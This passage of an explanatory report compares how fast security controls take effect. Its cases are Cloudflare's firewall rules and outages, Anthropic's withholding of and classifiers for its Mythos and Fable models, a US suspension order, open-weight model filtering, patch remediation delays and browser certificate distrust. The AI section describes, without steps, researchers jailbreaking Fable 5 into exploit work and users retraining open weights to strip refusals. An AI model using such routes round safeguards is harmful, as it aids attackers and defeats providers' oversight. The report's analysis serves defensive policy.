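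Vercel also had a second protection behind the firewall, where its customers' programs run, which let it see what the firewall had missed. From that data it concluded with high confidence that the firewall had been extremely effective. This is better evidence than a count of blocked requests, although Vercel was judging its own product.

The value of the extra time depends on how quickly owners patch. Suppose a filter holds for 30 days before someone finds a way around it. If half of the remaining unpatched sites behind it install the patch each week, about 5% are still vulnerable when it fails. If it takes 26 days for half of them to patch, 45% are still vulnerable. Owners who feel safe behind a filter may put off patching, and both React and Cloudflare told them not to rely on the filter.

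Filters do have an advantage when one patch isn't enough. Within days of React2Shell, researchers disclosed two more flaws in the same part of React, and the first fix for one of them was incomplete. Owners had to update again, while Cloudflare added its rules centrally. Those rules already blocked attacks on some React flaws disclosed in May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026).

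### The outage of 5 December

Cloudflare's firewall inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's contents. Next.js accepts requests of up to a megabyte by default, so Cloudflare decided to raise its limit to match. During the gradual rollout, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool then, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

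They did this through a global configuration system, which sent the change to every server within seconds instead of in stages. The servers could quickly disable a malfunctioning rule, but Cloudflare had never used this feature on a rule that runs another set of rules, as the testing tool did. An older version of Cloudflare's software correctly skipped the rule, but failed when it looked for the rule's results and found none. The mistake had been in the code for years.

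From 08:47 UTC, affected sites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves, returned an error message to nearly every visitor. The failure hit only paying customers on the older software who had the managed rules switched on, and who therefore had the React protection. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident after three minutes. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later, about 25 minutes after the failure began. When a fault lies on a provider's own servers, the provider can usually send out the fix through the same channel, as quickly as the fault spread. In the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

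### "Fail Small" and the speed of emergency changes

Cloudflare had caused a longer outage in much the same way on 18 November, when a faulty data file reached its whole network at once. On 19 December it announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work. Cloudflare already released new versions of its software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically restored the old version if something broke. The plan was to put configuration changes, which had skipped these steps, through the same process. Engineers would also make the systems handle faulty input better and ensure that staff could reach their emergency tools during an outage.

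The work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers use Cloudflare with their own blocks of internet addresses, and engineers were automating the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted. A bug made the new program treat every block as one to remove. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The damage was limited because the program worked through the blocks gradually. Full recovery still took more than six hours because the system for quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use.

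Cloudflare had promised to finish by the end of March and announced completion on 1 May (*Code Orange*, 2026). A new tool called Snapstone bundles configuration changes, releases them in stages, monitors the effect and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new configuration, it keeps the old one where possible. Otherwise, depending on the service, it either lets traffic through with reduced functions or stops it. Letting traffic through keeps a site online, but if the service is a security filter, attacks can pass too. On 7 April more than 200 employees practised using the emergency tools.

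Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes therefore no longer reach its whole network in seconds. The company does not say how long the stages take, but the React2Shell rule went live nearly a day before the announcement, so even a six-hour rollout would have covered every customer with the rules switched on before the first known attack. When attacks are already under way, the sites updated last stay exposed longest. For one of its services, Cloudflare now updates free customers first and its most critical systems more slowly. If it sent out emergency firewall rules in that order, the sites that matter most would get them last.

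## Restricting access to an AI model: Claude Mythos in 2026

Cloudflare could shield many websites at once because their traffic passed through its servers. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has even more control, since it decides who may use the model and which requests the model answers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic used this control to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, from the public. In June the US government sent Anthropic an order that took two related models offline worldwide within hours.

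### What a provider can control

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers its developer sets during training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that people who use a hosted model never see the weights. Users send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back. Every request goes through the company's machines, so the company can choose which accounts may use the model and can switch it off for everyone.

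Anthropic also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse in what users ask and what the model writes. When a classifier detects something suspicious, the company can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic keeps a record of all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, which helps it find attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests.

Closing accounts or turning off a model takes hours at most because it only requires a change of settings. A good classifier takes much longer to build, because finding a flaw to fix it looks a lot like finding one to attack. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, then often gets only those requests through.

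### Two months from announcement to release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan a general release. It had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to search their own software for flaws. So could more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more.

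*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined whether the model justified this caution. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models write exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It could not determine how much better the model was at finding flaws. Defenders found many more flaws after April, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free usage, which meant far more people were looking. The model found a single minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data.

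Withholding an unreleased model is the fastest defence. Time to availability, deployment and coverage are all zero, and everyone outside the programme is covered from the start. Preparing the safeguards for a wider release was slower. In April, Anthropic planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards yet.

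A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, having judged its safeguards robust enough. It didn't explain what had changed in that week, though it had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

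Time to availability for these safeguards was 63 days from the April announcement, but the true figure is longer because the classifiers extended others that Anthropic was already running. Time to deployment and time to coverage were again close to zero, since every request to Fable 5 passed through the classifiers from the first day.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

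Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and its account appeared in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

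Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everybody that same day. How precisely a provider can restrict access therefore depends on what it already knows about its users when the order comes. Anthropic has since built up a programme that verifies security professionals. In October, six months after the Mythos announcement, it expanded the programme to three levels of access.

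The government could act so fast because export rules already let the Commerce Department send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter imposing a new licence requirement. The department has done this fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

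Export-control law was a doubtful fit for this case. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Companies had also relied on three opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014 for the view that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A government that planned to use such orders regularly would probably need a clearer law.

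Restoring access took far longer than removing it. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic took at most 18 days to close this one known gap, compared with at least two months for the first set of safeguards.

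It is unclear how much harm the outage prevented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical case to weigh against it. There was also no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is, though Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

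| Control | Time to availability | Time to deployment and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding an unreleased model | none | immediate, for everyone outside the programme |
| Switching off a released model | none, as the law and the switch existed | a few hours, for all users |
| A new classifier against one known jailbreak | at most 18 days | one day |
| The first full set of safeguards | at least 63 days | immediate, for all requests |

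### What defenders did with the time

The restriction was meant to give defenders an adaptation buffer, the head start that Toner described. The buffer began no later than 7 April, but its end is harder to date. For someone who distrusts Fable's safeguards, it ended on 9 June. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and some might release theirs without safeguards. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos was seven months ahead of trend would put the end at about November. So defenders had between two months and a little over a year.

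Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found flaws very quickly. They had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. Some clearly fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser.

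For open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, Anthropic published counts for each stage from finding flaws to patching them. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as that serious. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. If the same share of the unchecked flaws were that serious, there were about 3,900 serious flaws in total. Less than three weeks before Fable 5 came out, maintainers had fixed around 2% of them.

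The figure is low partly because of timing. By convention, maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so a flaw reported on the day of the April announcement could have stayed open until 6 July without exceeding that limit. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But the people who check and repair code were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

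The count had improved only modestly about five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic listed 26,153 findings of all severities, of which about 2,500 had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, or 8% and 17% of those reported. At the same pace, just entering the remaining findings in the ledger would take more than three years.

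Hiring more people to check findings would help, but they still need to be checked before they go to maintainers. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Sending maintainers all the findings at once, unchecked, would make the dangerous flaws harder to pick out from the minor ones.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call Mythos an easy case in some ways, because a few weeks' head start might have been all that defenders needed. This fits companies that own their code, but not the volunteer projects. In three weeks, business customers using another Anthropic tool, with a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic's figures leave out the time organisations need to install a patch.

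### When anyone can download the weights

All of these controls depend on the weights staying on the provider's servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. The developer can't cut off a user's access or shut the model down, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a government may have no way to undo such a release.

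On 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3, according to Forkast. British and American government testers had just evaluated K3's ability to carry out a simulated attack on a computer network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for the previous best open-weight model. So K3 did not match Mythos, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the same tests).

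For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried a control that works without a server and applies to every copy of the model, including those that criminals download. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns by trial and error. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filter.

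The filter had only a small effect, though. The older K3 had scored 33% on the test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training would have added 57.5 points, and the filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. One reason may be that Moonshot began filtering late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

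Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. By that standard, a score of 81% may be acceptable, since the best closed models are stronger. But criminals cannot freely use Mythos 5, so K3.1 Pro's value to them depends on how much it improves on the models they can already download.

Moonshot has not said when it decided to filter the data. About three months passed between the release of K3's weights and the launch of K3.1 Pro in late October, and the decision had to come before the later training was finished. To keep the same material out of the base model, Moonshot would have had to decide before it trained K3. When it launched K3.1 Pro, the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. If, after such a release, someone finds a dangerous ability that the filter missed, Moonshot can correct the next model but cannot change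 the copies people have already downloaded.

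## Fixes that each organisation must install itself

The makers of most business software are in much the same position as Moonshot after it publishes a model's weights. They can write a fix, but each customer has to install it on its own machines. Security teams call the customer's part remediation, which means fixing a known flaw by patching, reconfiguring or removing the affected system. In 2025 remediation took organisations a median of 43 days, even for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

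### What happens after the fix arrives

Before installing a patch, a company has to know which of its machines need it. It then tests whether the patch breaks anything, finds a time when the system can be off, and often waits for a supplier to approve the change. Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace points out in Security Magazine that companies that delay are not necessarily negligent, especially if they depend on old or industrial systems.

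Many large companies use programs from the German firm SAP for accounting, orders, stock and payroll, which run on a software layer called NetWeaver. A NetWeaver flaw was among the three that attackers exploited most in 2025, according to ERP News' *One Year After CVE-2025-31324*. Suppose a manufacturer learns of a similar flaw today (the durations here are illustrative). The security team needs four days to find every copy of the program, including one that a former subsidiary set up in a warehouse. The contractor that runs the system takes two weeks to confirm that the patch works with the add-ons it maintains. Staff then spend two weeks checking on a test copy that orders still reach the factory and payroll is still correct. The finance department allows one shutdown a month, so a tested patch waits about 15 days on average to be installed.

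Installing the fix is harder at a chemical plant. Its controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and operate pumps, run continuously except for an annual maintenance stop. Engineers look for the affected controllers partly in paper records, because scanning the network can disturb old devices. The maker of the control system guarantees only the software versions it has tested, and it needs two months to approve the fixed one. The plant then waits for the annual stop to install it.

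| Step | SAP system, days | Plant controller, days |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the affected machines | 4 | 14 |
| Approval by the supplier | 14 | 60 |
| Testing | 14 | 14 |
| Average wait for a shutdown | 15 | 182 |
| Total | 47 | 270 |

If the plant finishes testing just after the annual stop, the fix takes about 15 months in total. Shutting the plant down early would lose days of production, and restarting a chemical process is risky. In the meantime, engineers can cut the controller off from the office network or block the kind of traffic the attack needs.

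Actual delays are similar in length. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a 2026 report by Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, compared 52 flaws that attackers had exploited. Half of the affected office computers and similar devices typically had the fix within 14 days, because companies can update them automatically. The median was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, Oracle's software for running business programs, and 232 days for one in Cisco's network equipment.

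### Where the 43 days come from

The 43-day figure comes from the 2026 edition of the Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has catalogued as exploited in confirmed attacks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch such a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and the share of flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

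Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, and the rest had no completion date. The 43 days therefore presumably cover only the fixed flaws, so the typical flaw takes longer.

Qualys contributed data to Verizon's study and published a longer analysis. It covers 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations over the four years ending in October 2025. Each record tracks one flaw on one machine from the day Qualys's scanner first detected it. Among the records that ended in a fix, the median time to fix was nine days. This is consistent with Verizon's longer figure, which measures the time until an organisation had fully patched a flaw. A company with 200 machines may fix 150 of them within nine days and the last one after six weeks.

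People also cite a much longer delay of five months and ten days for complex applications. This figure, from Qualys' *Enterprise Remediation Benchmark* (2026), is an average over the patches that companies most often delayed, such as those for Java, .NET, Visual C++ and Citrix Workspace, so it is a poor guide to business software in general. Most of these products are components that other programs need in order to run, and an update can break any of those programs, which helps explain the delay.

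Qualys has an interest in presenting a gloomy picture, because it sells the kind of automated remediation its report recommends. However, the data come from machine logs rather than opinions, and organisations that pay for scanning probably fix flaws faster than others. A more specific reason for caution is that the main part of the report gives about 12% of machines as still vulnerable 90 days after CISA listed a flaw, while the appendix gives 20.6% after 91 days. Qualys says that the two parts cover different twelve-month periods and that figures may differ "slightly", but this difference is large.

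Surveys give a more optimistic picture. Adaptiva's *State of Patch Management Report 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 200 IT and security professionals by another seller of patching tools, reports that most organisations deploy patches within six days. The respondents may have been thinking of the day they start sending out a patch.

### The formula and the long tail

With a half-life of 43 days, the coverage formula gives a covered share of 1 − 2^(−t/43) after *t* days. That share reaches 90% after 143 days and 99% after 286. The table compares the open share from the formula with the open share Qualys measured in the latest year, counting from the day CISA listed each flaw.

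| Days | Still open, formula with *h* = 43 | Still open, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 9% |

The comparison is rough, since Verizon's median covers whole organisations and Qualys's curve covers individual machines. But no single half-life would fit the measured column, because patching slowed over the year. In the first four weeks, the share of unpatched machines halved about every 22 days. At the pace between days 28 and 91, halving it would have taken 82 days, and at the pace in the second half of the year, more than 300. Over the last twelve weeks, the share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, a half-life of about two years.

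This happens when machines that are updated quickly are mixed with machines that are updated slowly. Automatic updates soon fix the laptops, so the remainder consists more and more of servers and network equipment with monthly or yearly shutdowns, along with machines that nobody ever updates. At the end of the year, 47 million of 527 million records were still open, compared with the 1.5 million expected from the formula.

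For the flaws in CISA's catalogue, time to availability, counted from the day a flaw becomes public, is often zero because vendors usually publish the patch when they announce the flaw. Time to deployment can also be close to zero, and organisations had fixed about 12% of the affected machines before CISA even listed the flaw. Time to coverage is four weeks for 65% of machines and a year for 91%. At the pace of the last twelve weeks of that year, 99% would take more than six years.

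The early stage of patching has not become faster either. In each of the four years, organisations fixed only about 40% of affected machines within a week of detecting the flaw. runZero's *beyond bugs* reports Verizon's suggestion that this might be the "speed of light" for remediation, a theoretical limit. Chrome's updates can reach most users faster, so the limit does not apply to all patching, but it may well hold for work that depends on people's approval and on scheduled shutdowns.

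That work has grown quickly. The number of records rose almost eightfold in four years, partly because Qualys's customers scanned more machines. The median time to a fix barely changed, but the number of machines still unfixed four weeks after a listing grew from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes that teams have not slowed down but have far more to fix.

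### How an attack can come at minus seven days

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days. This time is counted from the release of the vendor's patch, so the negative figure means that, on average, the first known attack came seven days before the patch.

The figure is a mean, and a few very early attacks can pull it far down. Suppose attackers use one flaw 40 days before its patch and three others 3, 4 and 5 days after theirs. The mean is minus seven days, although three of the four patches came out before the attacks. The mean also covers only exploited flaws, which are rare. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted 357 that attackers could exploit over a network and had exploited, with working attack code available.

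Qualys studied 52 flaws, measuring time from public disclosure instead. Attackers exploited 26 of them before disclosure and three on the day itself. Defenders had a head start on the other 23, but in about 17 of those cases the average organisation took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to first exploit it. For example, attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, while organisations took 242 days on average to fix it. One gang used it to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on victims' servers. Qualys picked the 52 flaws because it had complete timelines for them, and acknowledges that this may favour famous cases.

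### What a three-day deadline could achieve

In 2026 CISA gave US government agencies three days to fix some of the most dangerous flaws. Qualys's data suggests that few organisations could do this today. An organisation that fixes 40% of its machines in the first week, working at a steady pace, would fix about a fifth in three days.

Follina, a flaw in Microsoft's diagnostic tool, shows how much a three-day fix would help. It let attackers take over a computer by getting someone to open a Word document. Groups linked to China used it against Tibetan organisations and others for a month before it became public. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money, used it later.

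Qualys measures the potential damage from an attacker in exposure-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stayed open. The average organisation had about 400 such machines and accumulated about 33,000 exposure-days. About 12,000 of these fell in the month before disclosure, when no deadline could have helped. If the organisation had fixed everything within three days of disclosure, it would have added at most 1,200 more (400 × 3), bringing the total to about 13,200, a 60% reduction.

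A fast fix comes too late for the first victims of many flaws, but it protects the much larger number attacked afterwards. Onapsis, which sells protection for SAP systems, reports in *How the 2026 Verizon DBIR Highlights the Vulnerability Patching Paradox in SAP* that attackers now routinely exploit critical flaws on a mass scale within five days of disclosure. In Qualys's sample, attackers first used a flaw in the login system of F5 network devices four days after its disclosure. An organisation that fixed it within three days would have been protected a day before the attacks began, but the median time to a fix was 231 days.

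Even perfect patching would not prevent most breaches. Exploited flaws were the starting point of 31% of breaches, the largest single share, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The rest began in other ways, such as stolen passwords.

### Whether AI speeds up the work or adds to it

In the summer of 2026, AI appeared mainly to be adding to the work of installing fixes. Microsoft fixed an average of 103 flaws a month in 2025, more than 200 in June 2026 and 627 in July, according to TechTarget's *Over 600 CVEs*. ERP Today's *July Patch Day Gave an AI Wake-Up Call* reports that SAP and the business software company ServiceNow also released fixes for critical flaws in July. The number of fixes in Chrome had risen too. Gabe Knuth, the analyst who wrote the TechTarget article, thinks AI models that find flaws are the likely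 cause, but he calls the evidence correlation, not proof. His employer has business relationships with technology vendors.

The number of flaws overstates the extra work, because Microsoft fixes several flaws with one patch. Knuth's ratios of flaws to patches imply about 47 patches in an average month of 2025, around 30 in June and 68 in July. July had six times as many flaws as an average month but less than 50% more patches. A patch that changes more of the program probably needs more testing, though, and skipping one that fixes more flaws leaves more of them open.

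This surge can't explain the increase from 32 days to 43, because Verizon's data ended in October 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Organisations were already falling behind. *Security Stagflation*, by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, reports that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier.

AI can also help install patches. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, two people from security companies say it can match patches to affected machines, pick out the most urgent ones and write tests. Some installation is already automated. Qualys's tools installed 150 million patches in a year, about 40 million of them without anyone's approval. Most of that automation involves simple programs, such as Chrome or Zoom, that rarely cause trouble when updated.

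Some of the remaining delay is habit. Knuth describes an IT director who waits three to six months before installing any patch, in case it causes problems, although nothing about the organisation requires such caution. Automatic installation in stages would save such a director months. The CrowdStrike outage is a reason to install in stages, and Knuth also wants a person to be able to stop the rollout.

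If AI cut finding the machines and testing to one day each in the two earlier examples, the SAP system would take 31 days to fix instead of 47, and the plant controller 244 instead of 270. Prior agreements would save more time. If the SAP supplier promised to approve emergency patches within two days, and the finance department accepted an emergency shutdown at three days' notice, the SAP fix would take a week. The plant would need a second controller that can take over while the first restarts, and its engineers could install that only during an annual stop.

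## Trust rules enforced by browsers: website certificates

Browser makers can pressure website owners to make a change by setting a date after which any site that has not made it shows visitors a full-page warning. By contrast, a manufacturer that runs SAP can put off a patch for months, and nobody outside the company can make it hurry. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have used their browsers to shut out companies that issue website certificates, once within days and once over 21 months. Together with Apple, they are now making site owners renew their certificates at least every 47 days, a change they are phasing in over four years.

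### What a certificate proves

When someone opens their bank's website, the messages pass through other people's equipment, such as a café's wireless router. Whoever controls that equipment could answer in the bank's place. The browser therefore asks the server for a certificate, a file that ties a web address to a public key. The server must also prove that it has the matching private key, which the site's owner keeps secret. An impostor can copy the public certificate but can't supply this proof without the private key.

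Anyone could write a certificate that names the bank, so the certificate also needs a signature. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks whether an applicant controls a web address and then signs the certificate. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the authorities they accept, known as a root store. A browser can therefore accept a certificate from a site it has never visited, because an authority on the list signed it.

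Any authority in the root store can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts every site's users at risk. But a browser maker can remove an authority from the store with the same kind of central push that delivers Chrome's updates. Every site that relies on that authority then has to get a certificate from another one.

### DigiNotar: a week

On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July began issuing false certificates. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) identified 531 of them in *Black Tulip*, the report of the official investigation, but could not rule out more because the intruder had tampered with the records. An attacker used a false certificate for Google's addresses to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

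DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July. It revoked the ones it found, declaring them invalid, and thought it had contained the problem. It did not tell Mozilla, although some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own site. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own certificates.

Microsoft removed DigiNotar from the root store of Windows Vista and later versions the next day, 29 August. Mozilla heard of the problem that day and released new versions of Firefox late the following evening (Nightingale, 2011, *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate*). Time to availability was about a day, and time to deployment was hours. Windows computers refresh their stored copy of the list every seven days, so Microsoft's *Protecting yourself from attacks that leverage fraudulent DigiNotar digital certificates*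 (2011) gave 5 September as the last day on which an attack on Internet Explorer users with those versions might work. Time to coverage for them was a week. Protecting them took 48 days from DigiNotar's own discovery, and 41 of those days passed before Microsoft and Mozilla acted.

Mozilla's first fix removed DigiNotar from the list, but a browser could still accept its certificates if another authority had also signed for the company. On 6 September Mozilla added an explicit block (Mozilla, 2011).

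The speed caused problems for the Netherlands, where DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates, many of them to public bodies. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates. It dropped the exemption within days, after an audit led the government to withdraw its assurances (Mozilla, *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, 2011). Microsoft also delayed a further update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request (Forstrom, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, 2011).

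The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, expected to replace the certificates on websites within days, but replacing those used for connections between computers took longer. According to the magazine CIO, the vehicle registration authority had to switch at the same moment as the police and insurers it exchanged data with, or the connections would fail. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, and most of its remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November.

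### Symantec: 21 months

In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list pointed out questionable certificates from Symantec, which ran authorities under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Google investigated, and the number of suspect certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known of security weaknesses at those organisations.

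Google's case against Symantec rested on careless checks, while an attacker already had DigiNotar's false certificates. Symantec was also far bigger, and by early 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. Google warned that if it dropped such a large authority at once, people would see so many errors that they would learn to ignore security warnings.

Google announced its final dates on 27 July 2017. Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and all others from Symantec's old systems starting in October 2018. Google's first proposal had aimed for August 2017. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) relays Google's reasons for ruling out the releases in between. October 2017 gave site owners too little notice. The December release fell in the weeks when many companies forbid changes to their systems, and test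 versions of the January release would have appeared during the same freeze. The release after that was prepared too close to the new year. Avoiding the holidays accounts for roughly half of the nine months before the first cut-off.

A scan by Rapid7 (2017) found about 7.3 million valid certificates from Symantec's three largest brands, and nearly 525,000 that would fail at the first cut-off. Replacements were free, but many owners waited. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular websites still had certificates that browsers were about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. On 10 October, a week before Chrome's final cut-off, Mozilla (2018) wrote that the share was still well over 1% and postponed its own cut-off. These two figures imply that the share halved about every six weeks at best, much like the patching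 delays in Verizon's study.

Google began showing the warnings on 17 October, at first to a small share of Chrome users, and extended them to everyone over the next several weeks (Google, *Distrust of the Symantec PKI*, 2018).

In June 2024, Google chose a gentler method for Entrust, another authority that had repeatedly broken the rules. Chrome would reject only certificates that Entrust issued after a cut-off that autumn. Site owners could keep their existing certificates until they expired, then get new ones from a different authority. Certificates could last up to 398 days, so the old ones would take about 13 months to run out. This method suits an authority whose existing certificates are probably genuine, but it would have been useless against DigiNotar's intruder.

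### Why a certificate should expire sooner

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the common rules for certificates. On 11 April 2025 it adopted ballot SC-081v3, a proposal from Apple that cuts the maximum certificate lifetime in three steps. Of the 30 participating authorities, 25 voted for it and five, including Entrust, abstained. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that all four browser makers voted in favour.

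| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse its check of who controls the web address |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

A thief who copies a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the certificate's life, the thief has half of it left on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the final one. The same holds when a web address changes hands and the previous owner still has a valid certificate for it.

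Revocation is supposed to make browsers stop trusting a certificate at once, but it often fails. To check whether the authority has revoked a certificate, the browser has to make an extra connection, which slows the page down or gets no answer. Many browsers skip the check. Expiry needs no extra connection, because the browser only compares the date in the certificate with the clock.

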